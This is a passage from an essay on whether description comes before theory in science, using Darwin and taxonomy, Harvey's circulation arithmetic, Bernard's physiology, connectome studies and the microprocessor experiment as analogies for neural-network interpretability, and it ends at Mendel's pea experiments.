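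Another obstacle was the theory that every organism has existed in miniature since the Creation and merely unfolds at birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evolution to 1872*, most naturalists from the late seventeenth century accepted some form of it. Anyone who did had to regard species as fixed, whatever they thought about classification. Buffon rejected this theory and had little use for essences, yet he did not conclude that one species turns into another. Linnaeus, the supposed essentialist, later in life suspected that new species arise when existing ones cross. Essentialism is therefore a poor predictor of who believed in fixed species.

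Cataloguing may have done harm in a simpler way, because a naturalist who has to file each specimen under one name has little reason to record how much specimens with the same name differ. Darwin needed this information and spent years collecting it.

### Gould's birds and the first notebook

When Darwin returned from the voyage of the *Beagle* in October 1836, he did not yet believe that species change. He had brought back mockingbirds from the Galápagos Islands, which he took for three varieties of one species, and some small seed-eating birds, which he took for members of four different families. The Zoological Society of London's ornithologist John Gould examined the birds and by March 1837 had concluded that the mockingbirds were three separate species and that the seed-eaters, now called Darwin's finches, were closely related species of a single new genus.

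Gould's ranking mattered because nearly everybody agreed that varieties arise naturally, so the mockingbirds would have needed no explanation if they were only varieties. If they were species, then neighbouring islands with much the same climate had each received their own mockingbird, and all of them resembled the mockingbirds of South America, the nearest continent. It was easier to suppose that South American birds had colonised the islands and that their descendants had changed. Darwin became convinced of species change that month. Gould did not believe in it, so he cannot have bent his identifications to support it.

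The birds also show how a collector without a theory can fail to record an important fact. Darwin mostly did not record which island each finch came from, because he saw no reason to. He later had to rely on better-labelled birds that his shipmates had collected.

Darwin also had evidence from fossils. On the coast of Argentina, he had dug up the bones of giant extinct mammals, along with many-sided bony plates like those of an armadillo. He knew enough of the existing classification to see that these animals were related to the sloths and armadillos that still live in South America. Without a classification that already grouped sloths, armadillos and their extinct relatives, the similarity between the continent's past and present animals would have been much harder to notice.

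In the summer of 1837, Darwin began a notebook on species change, which historians call Notebook B. He soon used taxonomists' experience to test an older claim by the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that living things form continuous series and that the gaps between groups would close as collectors found the missing forms. Darwin asked London naturalists whether this was happening. They told him that species did get harder to separate as collections grew, but that genera became clearer, and that nobody had found true links between the great groups.

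Darwin explained the gaps between genera by extinction. Under the words "I think", he drew one ancestral species whose branches end in 25 others, 13 of them living and 12 extinct. He assumed that the total number of species stays about the same over time, so if one ancient species has 13 living descendants, 12 of its contemporaries must have left none. In the drawing, several extinct species lie between a cluster marked A and the rest. A naturalist who sees only the living species finds a wide gap there and calls A a separate genus. If the intermediate species had survived, there would be no clear place to draw the line.

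The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Taxonomy was the reason for Darwin's theory* (2009) summarises Winsor's argument, made the same year, that taxonomy was the foundation of Darwin's theory. She thinks the arrangement of species into groups within groups gave Darwin his problem. Between March 1837 and September 1838, he accepted that species descend from common ancestors but did not yet know what caused them to change. Winsor compares him in this period with Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits without knowing what moved them.

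The notebook supports her, since it shows Darwin using taxonomists' judgements to reach and then refine the idea of common descent. But the pattern was less obvious in the catalogues than it now seems. Linnaeus compared plant groups to territories on a map, each touching several neighbours. The zoologist William Macleay arranged animals in circles of five, and Darwin took that idea seriously for a while. Many taxonomists thought the higher groups existed only for convenience. In 1774 the botanist Johannes Rühling published a diagram of plant affinities with a root, branches and leaves, but according to *Categorizing Ideas about Trees*, he was not thinking of evolution. The catalogues were compatible with a map, a set of circles or a tree, and Darwin chose the tree partly because of evidence from islands and fossils.

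### Barnacles and other people's floras

Darwin wrote out his theory, including natural selection, in a sketch of 1842 and an essay of 1844. His best-known descriptive work came later, so he cannot have got the idea from it.

In September 1845, the botanist Joseph Hooker complained to his friend Darwin about a French author who had written on species without describing them in detail. Darwin took the remark to heart and replied that it was painfully true that hardly anyone has a right to examine the question of species who has not minutely described many. Hooker assured him that he had meant someone else. The exchange may have pushed Darwin towards studying barnacles, but when he began in October 1846 he meant only to describe one odd species from the coast of Chile. To understand it he had to compare it with others, and he finished in 1854 with four volumes on the living and fossil barnacles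 of the world.

Darwin's work on barnacles changed his theory. In 1844 he had thought that wild organisms vary very little, so natural selection could often act only after a change in conditions had produced variation. After dissecting hundreds of barnacles, he told Hooker that every part of every species varies slightly. He admitted that this was a nuisance when he had to decide where one species ended, but it pleased him as a theorist because selection would always have material to work on.

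The theory also helped Darwin interpret what he saw in the barnacles. Most barnacles are hermaphrodites, but in a few species he found tiny males attached to a much larger female, and in a related species he found similar males attached to hermaphrodites. Another anatomist might easily have listed the tiny animals as parasites. In 1848 Darwin told Hooker that he would never have worked this out if his theory had not convinced him that a hermaphrodite species must pass by small steps into one with separate sexes. The hermaphrodites with extra males were such a step.

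In his autobiography, Darwin still doubted whether the barnacles had been worth so much time. The work probably raised his standing, since after 1854 nobody could dismiss him as Hooker had dismissed the Frenchman, but the gain is hard to measure.

In the 1850s, Darwin reasoned that if varieties are species in the making, then a genus that has produced many species should still be producing varieties. Species in large genera should therefore have recorded varieties more often than species in small genera. There would be no reason to expect this if God had created each species separately. Darwin checked the prediction using floras, published books in which other people had listed the plants of a country with their known varieties.

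In July 1857 Darwin's neighbour John Lubbock showed him that he had been doing his calculations wrong. Darwin started again with Hooker's flora of New Zealand, dividing its species into two nearly equal groups, one from the larger genera and one from the smaller.

| | Species | Species with recorded varieties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of four or more species | 339 | 51 | 15.0% |
| Genera of three or fewer species | 323 | 37 | 11.5% |

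If small genera varied as often as large ones, 323 species should have included about 48½ with varieties:

$$51 \times \frac{323}{339} \approx 48.6$$

They included only 37. Darwin told Lubbock that the result went the way he wanted, but not strongly enough for him to trust it unless it proved general. He was right to be cautious, because if genus size made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

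So he repeated the count. The *Origin* reports that he divided the plants of twelve countries and the beetles of two districts in this way, and that species in the larger genera had varieties more often every time. Fourteen such results are much better evidence than one, but they are not fourteen independent tests, because floras of different countries share species and the botanists who wrote them shared habits. The same pattern would appear if botanists looked harder for varieties in large genera, or were quicker there to rank a form as a variety. But most of these botanists believed that species were fixed, so they had no motive to help Darwin. A catalogue compiled before a theory exists has this advantage, and no later catalogue can have it to the same degree.

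### Nested groups in the *Origin*

In the *Origin*'s only diagram, Darwin follows eleven species of a single genus, labelled A to L, over a very long time. Species A leaves eight descendants, species I leaves six, F survives unchanged, and the other eight die out. The descendants of A resemble each other because they have a recent common ancestor. They differ from the descendants of I because the two lines have changed separately and the species that once connected them are extinct. Naturalists would therefore place the two sets in different genera, or even in different subfamilies. Over a long enough time, the same process produces genera within families and families within orders.

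Darwin also had to explain why lines of descent diverge, a problem he had overlooked in the 1840s. He argued that a piece of land supports more life when its inhabitants differ, just as a meadow can feed more plants if they root at different depths. The descendants that differ most from their relatives face the least competition and survive more often.

The fact that species fall into groups within groups is weak evidence of common descent by itself, because people can sort anything into nested groups. A librarian can sort books by subject and then by author, or by height and then by colour, but the two schemes will disagree. Organisms are different, because groups based on seeds tend to match groups based on flowers. Common descent explains the match, since relatives inherit all their parts from the same ancestors. Linnaeus's counts of stamens could not have revealed the match, because finding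 it requires comparing several traits. Classifications like Jussieu's, which draw on many traits, made that comparison possible.

Darwin claimed that descent was the hidden bond naturalists had been seeking in the natural system. He quoted Linnaeus's remark that the genus gives the characters and not the characters the genus, and took it as a sign that naturalists had sensed something more than resemblance. Thomas Henry Huxley, who later became Darwin's best-known defender, disagreed. In letters of 1857, he told Darwin that classification should be a catalogue of facts, like a census. Winsor's comment on the Evolving Thoughts post suggests that this disagreement made Darwin see how strong the argument from classification was. Darwin did not write his chapter on classification until March 1859, and in the 1842 and 1844 drafts the passage calling the nested groups a "truly wonderful fact" appears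 only in a separate later note. Taxonomy had helped him reach the idea of descent in 1837, but he was slow to make full use of it as proof.

### Where natural selection came from

Darwin's theory has two parts that readers could accept or reject separately. Common descent is the claim that related species come from shared ancestors, and natural selection is his explanation of how they changed. Nested groups are evidence for common descent, but they don't show what caused the changes. Evolving Thoughts points out that the traits most useful in the struggle for life are the least useful to a classifier, because unrelated animals that live in similar ways come to look alike. Dolphins and sharks, for example, both have fins and smooth, tapering bodies.

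Darwin found the missing cause in September 1838, when he read *Essay on the Principle of Population* by Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. Malthus argued that people can multiply much faster than their food. In the North American colonies the population had doubled about every 25 years. At that rate, a town of 1,000 people would have more than a million after 250 years. Since this does not generally happen, hunger, disease or restraint must be holding numbers down. Darwin applied this argument to animals and plants, which cannot grow more food or delay marriage. If far more are born than can survive, and they differ slightly, those with useful differences will survive more often and pass those differences on.

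This is good evidence that catalogues of species were not enough. Gould knew the birds better than Darwin did, and many other taxonomists had worked with the same nested groups for decades. But Darwin may have needed a catalogue as well as Malthus, so the stage claim is weakened only if somebody reached the theory without a catalogue. Malthus's argument also relied on population figures that other people had collected, so Darwin was still drawing on description, though of a different subject.

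Lamarck may be a counterexample. He argued from 1800 onwards that species change, and Hodge traces the theory to natural philosophy. On Hodge's account, Lamarck wanted to explain all living bodies as products of nature, without miracles. Buffon had proposed that heat formed the first large animals directly when the Earth was hotter. Lamarck thought the Earth had not cooled, so nature could never have made anything directly except the simplest organisms. Everything more complex must have developed from these over vast periods, as fluids moving inside the body gradually made it more elaborate. This argument starts from physics and does not rely on Linnaeus's classification, but Lamarck himself was an experienced classifier. He had published a flora of France, classified invertebrates for a living, and used classification to work out the order in which nature had produced the main groups.

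In 1844, Robert Chambers, an Edinburgh publisher and not a working naturalist, anonymously published *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, which described a steady development from a cloud of gas to human beings. The book sold very well. Chambers proposed that species change without having described any species himself, although he borrowed heavily from published accounts of fossils and embryos. He had no convincing mechanism, and specialists attacked his many factual mistakes.

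Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner who grew fruit and timber, is a much better counterexample. He described natural selection in an appendix to *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, his 1831 book about supplying wood for warships, seven years before Darwin read Malthus. He wrote that organisms produce far more offspring than can live, that the weaker and less suited die early, and that descendants of the same parents may become distinct species in different circumstances. When Matthew pointed out the passage in a gardening magazine in 1860, Darwin admitted in print that Matthew had anticipated him by many years.

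In his reply, Matthew said he thought Darwin had worked slowly from fact to fact, whereas he himself had taken a general look at nature and found the principle almost self-evident. People's accounts of their own discoveries are unreliable, especially thirty years later and in a dispute over credit. But the idea of natural selection does require very few facts. Any breeder knows that offspring differ, that they resemble their parents, and that many die. Matthew didn't need a catalogue of species to think of selection, but for his larger claim that species had replaced each other over time, he relied on geologists' reports that the fossils of each age differ from those of the next.

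### Wallace

Alfred Russel Wallace reached natural selection independently of Darwin, and at first glance he makes the best case for collecting. He was an English surveyor who earned his living by catching birds and insects for museums and private buyers, first in the Amazon and then in what are now Indonesia and Malaysia. He took a thick catalogue of the world's birds to the East and filled it with notes. In 1855 he published a law, based on where related species live, that every new species has appeared close in space and time to a similar existing species. This is close to saying that one descends from the other. In February 1858, while ill with fever, he remembered reading Malthus years earlier and saw that the checks Malthus described on human population must also act on animals and remove the least fit.

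Darwin and Wallace were both collectors who had read Malthus, and both found natural selection. This does not establish that collecting and reading Malthus were what the discovery required, because the two cases are not independent. The two men were Englishmen of the same period who had read many of the same books, including Charles Lyell's geology, which discusses Lamarck at length. Hundreds of other collectors did not come close to the theory, and Matthew found it without collecting species.

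The order of events in Wallace's life also doesn't fit the stage claim. After reading *Vestiges* in 1845, he wrote to his friend Henry Bates that it was an ingenious hypothesis in need of more facts, and that it gave every observer of nature something to work on, since each fact would count for or against it. In 1847 he proposed that they study one family of animals thoroughly to investigate the origin of species, and the next year the two men sailed for the Amazon. Wallace collected because he already had an incomplete and poor theory from a writer who had done no fieldwork.

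### Finding the theory and proving it

The history supports the claim that cataloguing came before the theory of common descent and contributed to it. Dates alone can establish only the order, but Darwin's notebook shows him using Gould's rankings, the classification of sloths and armadillos, and taxonomists' reports about gaps. Nobody in this history reached a detailed theory of common descent without such material, but this does not prove that the material was necessary, since hardly anybody interested in species lacked it by 1837. Catalogues of species helped much less with natural selection, the part of the theory that corresponds to the training algorithm in comparisons with neural networks. Malthus supplied the decisive step, and Matthew's appendix is strong evidence against the claim that anyone had to catalogue species first.

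The evidence that catalogues helped to establish the theory is stronger. Matthew's statement was correct but had almost no effect. Chambers's book was famous, but specialists did not believe it. In July 1858, Lyell and Hooker had short papers by Darwin and Wallace read to the Linnean Society in London. The papers set out natural selection in full, but the society's president later remarked that the year had brought no striking discovery. Sixteen months after the meeting, Darwin published the same idea with his evidence from islands, fossils, barnacles, floras and classification, and within about fifteen years most British naturalists accepted that species descend from common ancestors.

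The comparison is imperfect, because a book from a respected naturalist reaches more people than a paper at a summer meeting. Description also had limits. Many of the same naturalists doubted for decades that natural selection was the main cause of change, and describing more barnacles or floras would not have convinced them, because they wanted to know how parents pass their traits to offspring.

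## From anatomy to physiology

Olah mainly compares interpretability to early anatomy, not to Linnaeus's work. Anatomy studies a body's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect, while physiology studies what those parts do. If description is enough to produce a theory, someone who knows a body's whole structure should be able to work out how it functions.

The usual example is the circulation of the blood. European anatomists described the heart and its vessels in detail during the sixteenth century, and in 1628 the English physician William Harvey argued that the heart pumps the same blood round the body again and again.

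### What Harvey had from the anatomists

Most physicians before Harvey followed Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. As Tonetti (2015) explains, Galen thought that the liver makes blood out of food and that the veins carry this blood to the flesh, which absorbs it as a field absorbs irrigation water. In his theory, some of the blood enters the right side of the heart, and its purest part seeps into the left side through pores in the wall between them. The left side then sends a livelier blood out through the arteries. The blood does not come back, so the liver must keep making more.

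Andreas Vesalius, who taught anatomy at Padua, published a large illustrated account of the human body in 1543. He corrected many of Galen's descriptions, which relied heavily on animals. He could find no pores in the wall of the heart, but he kept the theory that required them and marvelled that blood could sweat through passages too small to see. According to *From mummies to internal mammaries*, he offered no alternative to the accepted physiology.

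His successor Realdo Colombo did conclude from the missing pores that blood must pass from the right side of the heart through the lungs to the left. *The Heart Renaissance* lists two further reasons he gave. The vessel leading from the lungs to the heart, which Galen's followers thought was there to carry air and vapours, was full of blood, and the heart's valves close well enough to stop blood going back to the lungs. The physician Ibn al-Nafis had reached the same conclusion in the thirteenth century, but Harvey did not know his work.

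Harvey's teacher Hieronymus Fabricius described the valves of the veins, small flaps of membrane inside the vessels, in an illustrated treatise published in 1603. *Medical History from the Earliest Times* reports that he believed they slow the blood and spread it evenly, like locks and weirs on a river. This was a sensible guess for someone who thought that blood in the veins flows outwards from the liver. Another anatomist, Étienne, had described valves in the veins of the liver in 1545 and correctly said that they stop blood flowing backwards. His observation led to nothing further, because even Galen's followers agreed that the blood in those veins flows towards the heart.

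By 1628, Harvey could read about the route through the lungs and look at good pictures of the valves. But nobody had worked out how much blood the heart moves or seen how blood could get from an artery into a vein.

### Harvey's arithmetic

Harvey, in *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals*, writes that his dissections of living animals, the large size of the vessels and the arrangement of the valves made him wonder how much blood passes through the heart, and how quickly. He made a deliberately rough estimate. In a dead body he had found that the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood into the main artery, held more than two ounces. He supposed that it expels between a quarter and an eighth of its contents at each beat. His lowest figure was one drachm, which is an eighth of an ounce. He also assumed a thousand beats in half an hour, though he said the true number was higher.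 His pounds had twelve ounces, so the smallest total is

$$1000 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\ \text{oz} = 125\ \text{oz} = 10\ \text{lb}\ 5\ \text{oz}$$

He gave the totals for larger amounts too.

| Blood expelled per beat | Blood expelled in half an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 lb 5 oz |
| 2 drachms | 20 lb 10 oz |
| ½ ounce | 41 lb 8 oz |
| 1 ounce | 83 lb 4 oz |

If the liver made all this blood from food, it would have to make 500 pounds a day even on the lowest estimate, and nobody eats nearly enough for that. The veins would also run dry while the arteries burst. Harvey concluded that the blood must somehow get from the arteries into the veins and return to the heart. He imagined a critic replying that a cow can make several gallons of milk a day from what it eats, and answered that the heart moves as much in an hour or two.

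Harvey's numbers were poor. He claimed that the half-hour total is always more than all the blood in the body, but his lowest total, ten pounds five ounces, is about 3.7 litres, and an adult has about five. His lowest estimate for a sheep was three and a half pounds, although he had found that a sheep has up to four pounds of blood. His argument still holds because, as he added, even if the blood took an hour or a day to pass through the heart, there would be far too much of it for food to supply. A resting adult's heart pumps about 70 millilitres per beat, or roughly 150 litres in half an hour. That is forty times his lowest total, so his low estimates made his case look weaker than it was.

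Auffray and Noble (2009), in *Origins of Systems Biology in William Harvey's Masterpiece*, think Harvey would not have concluded that blood circulates without this calculation, which required very little description. He needed a rough volume for one chamber, a rough pulse rate, and the knowledge that the valves at the heart's exit stop blood from flowing back. A physician could have collected these facts long before 1628 if he had thought to ask how much blood goes through the heart. Galen knew about the valves, and Harvey quotes him on them at length.

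Auffray and Noble also describe cutting an artery as the key test of Harvey's prediction, because the body should then empty of blood in about half an hour. But Harvey presents this rapid bleeding as already familiar. Galen had written about it, and butchers knew that an ox with its throat cut bleeds out in less than a quarter of an hour. The theory explained an old observation, which is weaker support than a successful new prediction.

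### Bandages, valves and a snake

Harvey's experiments on the arm are more convincing and need only a strip of cloth. He tied it round the upper arm as tightly as the person could bear. The pulse at the wrist disappeared, and the artery just above the bandage throbbed and swelled. The hand kept its normal colour and slowly cooled. Then he loosened the bandage to the tightness that physicians used for drawing blood. Within ten or twelve heartbeats the hand was swollen and dark with blood, and the veins stood out below the bandage but not above it.

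The tight bandage closes both arteries and veins, so no blood enters the hand. The looser one closes the veins but lets the stronger arterial flow through. Blood therefore enters the hand through the arteries and normally leaves through the veins. When Harvey removed the bandage, the veins collapsed and the hand went pale again.

He then bandaged an arm so that its veins filled, pressed one finger on a vein, and with another finger pushed the blood upwards past the next valve. The stretch between the first finger and the valve stayed empty, even when he tried to force the blood back down. When he lifted the lower finger, the vein immediately filled from below. He suggested repeating this a thousand times and multiplying that number by the amount of blood moved each time, to see how much passes through a single vein.

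He also explained why his teacher had been wrong about what the valves are for. If they stopped blood from sinking into the lower parts of the body, those in the neck should face the other way, but they point towards the heart like all the rest. When he pushed a probe along a vein away from the heart, the valves blocked it, but it slid easily towards the heart.

In a live snake, whose heart beats slowly enough to watch, he pinched the great vein entering the heart. The vein emptied between his fingers and the heart, and the heart became paler and smaller. When he instead pinched the artery leaving the heart, the heart swelled and turned purple.

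Physicians had been tying bandages around arms to draw blood for centuries. They always tied the bandage above the cut, which makes sense only if the blood in the veins comes from the hand. Harvey remarked that almost all of them recommended ligatures on the authority of old writers and that very few understood how they work. Similarly, Fabricius had published good pictures of the valves in the veins but misunderstood their function. His description still helped Harvey, who needed to know that the valves existed and which way they faced.

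### The connection nobody had seen

If blood goes out through arteries and returns through veins, it has to cross from one to the other somewhere, but Harvey could not see where. He wrote that it passes through direct junctions, pores in the flesh, or both. According to *Capillary-Mitochondrial Oxygen Transport in Muscle*, he later boiled organs and examined them closely. He found some very fine vessels, but the capillaries that connect arteries to veins are too small to see with the naked eye.

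The idea of such a connection was much older than Harvey. Galen had supposed that arteries and veins exchange blood through tiny openings, but he considered this a minor leak between two separate systems. Harvey's theory required all the blood in the body to cross, continuously and in large amounts, so it would be in trouble if nobody could find a path.

Marcello Malpighi, an anatomist in Bologna, published the answer in 1661 in two letters to his friend Giovanni Alfonso Borelli. In the first, he reported that he could not find the junctions in the lungs. He had injected mercury and coloured fluids into the vessels, but the fluids forced new paths, so he could not tell natural passages from damage. He had also noticed a strange network around the lung's air sacs. As Tonetti recounts, he considered that it might consist of vessels but provisionally decided it was something nervous.

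He then turned to frogs, whose lungs are thin and nearly transparent. In an opened living frog, he saw blood moving in opposite directions in the arteries and the veins. It seemed to spill out at the ends of the arteries, and he was inclined to think that it fell into empty spaces from which the veins sucked it up. But the blood moved along winding paths and came together again at definite places, which it would not do if it were loose in a cavity. When he looked through a better lens at a frog's dried lung with blood still in it, he wrote, "My doubt was changed into certainty" (translated in Current Medical Digest's *Medical Classics*). He saw that the network he had taken for nerves was made of blood vessels, joined in rings and running from the artery to the vein.

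Malpighi had thus described the capillaries before he knew what they were. Harvey's theory gave him a reason to look for a junction, and his description of it completed the theory 33 years after Harvey proposed it. But the main discovery in Malpighi's first letter, that lungs consist of tiny air sacs and not of flesh, owed little to Harvey. He made it by inflating lungs, drying them and looking at them.

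### Did physiology grow out of anatomy?

Cunningham (2002), in *The pen and the Sword*, argues that the story of Harvey misrepresents both anatomy and physiology when it is told as a handover from anatomists who described the body to physiologists who explained it. He claims that from the 1530s until about 1800, physiology was a theoretical discipline that scholars practised with the mind and the pen, and that the people who cut open living animals regarded their experiments as anatomy. François Magendie and others created experimental physiology as a new discipline soon after 1800. A reviewer of Cunningham's later book, in *Andrew Cunningham, The Anatomist Anatomis'd*, judged the argument essentially right.

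Harvey fits this account. The Latin title of his book calls it an anatomical exercise, and he told his colleagues that he learned and taught anatomy from dissections, not books. If Cunningham is right, theories of how the body works existed beside anatomy for more than two and a half centuries. These theories were often wrong and used the anatomists' facts, but nobody waited for a complete description of the body before proposing them. The change after 1800 was that physiologists began to do the experiments themselves.

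Claude Bernard, Magendie's pupil, made this point forcefully. In the 1840s most chemists thought that only plants could make sugar and that animals got theirs from food. Bernard wanted to find out where in the body the sugar from food disappears. He fed a dog sugary food and found sugar in the blood leaving its liver. For comparison he fed another dog only meat, and was surprised to find sugar in the blood leaving its liver too. He detected the sugar with chemical tests, such as its effect on a copper solution. According to the reference article *Bernard, Claude*, he found sugar in the blood of fasting animals and in the liver itself in August 1848, and by October he had proposed that the liver makes it.

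In 1855 Bernard took the liver out of a dog immediately after killing it and ran water through the vessels until he could find no more sugar. A day later the liver contained plenty of sugar again, so it must have held some other substance that turns into sugar. Two years later he isolated this substance, glycogen. He got the idea for the experiment by accident. He usually measured the sugar in a liver twice in a row, but one day he ran out of time for the second measurement, and when he made it the next morning the figure was much higher. The English physician Frederick Pavy objected that much of the sugar forms only after death. Pavy was right that a living liver contains less sugar than Bernard had measured, but it does release sugar into the blood.

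Bernard set out the general argument in 1865, in the book translated as *An Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1927). He admitted that an anatomist can work out roughly what some structures do, because a skeleton is a set of levers and vessels are pipes. He gave Harvey's valves as an example. But he thought nobody could tell just by looking that a liver cell makes sugar or that a muscle fibre contracts.

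When anatomists find muscle fibres in an unfamiliar organ, they infer that it moves, and they are usually right. Bernard argued that such inferences rely on what earlier experimenters learned from living animals. As evidence he pointed to the spleen, the thyroid and the adrenal glands. Anatomists knew the structure of these organs as well as that of any muscle, but they could not say what the organs were for, because no experimenter had found out. They had guessed that the pancreas worked like a salivary gland because it looks like one, and experiments showed that they were wrong.

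The concession about levers and pipes is larger than it needs to be. Fabricius saw the valves clearly and compared them to weirs, so people can misunderstand even a simple mechanical part if they have the wrong idea of what flows through it. Bernard's reply still leaves anatomists a good deal to do. Once somebody has shown that fibres of a certain kind contract, every drawing that shows such fibres becomes evidence about function. Bernard also called anatomy the necessary basis of medical research and said that dissecting the living presupposes dissecting the dead, though he denied that description is enough.

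### Complete wiring diagrams

Bernard also asked what anyone could learn about the brain's functions from its form. He could not have had a full description of a nervous system, but biologists now have several. A nervous system consists of neurons, cells that send signals to one another mostly across small junctions called synapses. A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists the neurons and the synapses between them.

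In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from one picture to the next. They found 302 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

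In 1985, before the full wiring diagram was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to pick out the neurons that might make a worm back away from a touch on the head or move forward after a touch on the tail. They killed these neurons with a laser and checked which losses impaired the response. Without the diagram, they would have had far more candidates to test.

But four decades later nobody can predict from the diagram alone what a worm will do. A photograph of a synapse shows where it is but gives little information about how strong it is or whether it makes the next neuron more or less active. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells with which they have no synapse. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, which gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs.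 The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring. Some responses disappeared in mutant worms that cannot release certain drifting chemicals normally, so part of the difference came from signals that no wiring diagram shows. The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year, two groups showed how much a modeller can get from fly wiring by adding assumptions about what the diagram leaves out.

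Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole fly brain with a simple rule: each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and inferred from the images whether it excites or inhibits. They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which other neurons became active. Several of these neurons affected feeding when the researchers activated or silenced them in live flies. The method works best for short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. It assumes that all neurons follow the same rule and stay silent until stimulated, which is false in many parts of a brain.

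Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues combined wiring with a task. They built a model from the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that processes motion, leaving the properties of the cells and the strengths of their synapses to be learned. They then trained the model to detect movement in videos, as engineers train artificial networks. They never trained it on recordings from flies, but its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of living flies. The wiring alone would not have given this result, because the researchers also had to guess correctly what the circuit is for. They trained 50 copies from different starting points, and the copies did not all reach the same solution, so the wiring and the task together still leave some room for different mechanisms.

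Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in 2025 by simulating a "teacher" network, copying its wiring into a "student" whose neurons had different individual properties, and training the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student often matched the activity it was trained on while its other neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. So the same wiring can produce many patterns of activity. But training on recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons was often enough to make the whole student match the teacher.

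This suggests that collecting some structure and some function together is more efficient than finishing one first. The MICrONS consortium collected both for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, also in 2025. Its members recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. They could then check that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, which they could not have done with either dataset alone.

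### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

These diagrams might have failed to explain function only because they were incomplete. In their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by studying a system with a complete diagram, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed a 6502 and reconstructed all its transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, and all the connections between them. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip exactly and record all 3,510 transistors at every moment, much as interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network. Engineers also know how the chip works, so the two researchers could check whether an analysis had given the right answer.

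They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience. First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred each stopped only one or two games. The transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong are not specific to that game, though a neuroscientist with comparable results from a brain might conclude that they were. Each one does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, and the games rely on these jobs to different degrees.

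They also looked for transistors whose switching depended on the brightness of the latest point on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. They found some, though these transistors have no direct role in producing brightness. When they averaged the activity of whole regions of the chip, they got rhythms like those in brain recordings, but in the chip these rhythms mean very little. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns worked better, as some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. None of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

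Critics of the comparison point out that a chip is not much like a brain. Its transistors are nearly identical and it has little redundancy, so losing one is often fatal, whereas a brain loses neurons all the time without much effect. Jonas and Kording accepted such differences but replied that if the methods fail on a smaller, simpler and fully recorded system, nobody should assume that they succeed on a brain. This is reasonable, but a method could suit brains better than chips, so the failure lowers confidence in the methods without showing that they fail in neuroscience.

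I find another objection more damaging, which is that a video game is a bad experiment.

A neuroscientist studying vision would show an animal simple images that differ in one respect. The equivalent for a chip is a pair of short programs that differ in one instruction, for example one that adds two numbers and one that only copies them. Transistors that switch during the first program but not the second are probably involved in addition. Jonas and Kording ran their analyses without a hypothesis of this kind, so the failure they report is mainly a failure of collecting everything and then searching for patterns.

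An engineer who knows digital design can find the addition circuit in the same reconstruction of the chip, because she knows that a processor has to add and what such a circuit looks like.

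## Theory ahead of description: Mendel and the physicists in molecular biology

Harvey and Bernard both worked after centuries of anatomy, so their work cannot test the premise that description was the only route to a theory. The study of heredity offers two harder tests: the pea experiments of Gregor Mendel, a friar who taught science in Brünn (now Brno), and the work of the physicists who turned to biology from the 1930s.

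### Thousands of crosses and no law

Karl Friedrich von Gärtner, a German physician, gave up his practice and spent the last 25 years of his life crossing plants. He made thousands of crosses, and Hoppe, in *Gaertner, Karl Friedrich von*, calls his writings extremely rich in observations and the first comprehensive treatment of hybrids. Gärtner noticed that one parent's trait sometimes prevails in the offspring, and he looked for regularities over several generations. But he didn't follow single traits systematically or formulate a general rule.

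Mendel owned Gärtner's main book and wrote notes in it (Fairbanks, *Mendel and Darwin*, 2019). He opens his own paper, *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (Mendel, translated 2016), by saying that no earlier work had the scale and design needed to show how many different forms appear among a hybrid's descendants, which generation each belongs to, and in what proportions they occur.

Mendel's stated aim was to find a law, and he chose his plants to suit it. Peas normally fertilise themselves inside the closed flower, so stray pollen rarely spoils an experiment. He bought 34 varieties from seed merchants, grew them for two years to check that the offspring always resembled the parents, and kept 22. He ruled out traits that varied only by degree and kept seven that he could sort with confidence, such as round or wrinkled seeds, yellow or green seeds, and tall or short stems. Experts disagreed about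 whether his varieties belonged to one species or to several, and Mendel called the question completely unimportant for his experiments.

He also worked out why Gärtner's results had been so confusing. When the parents differ in one trait, the offspring of their hybrids come in three kinds, in proportions that take at least four plants to show. Each further trait multiplies the number of kinds by three and the number of plants by four. With seven traits there are

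$$3^7 = 2187 \text{ kinds among } 4^7 = 16384 \text{ plants}$$

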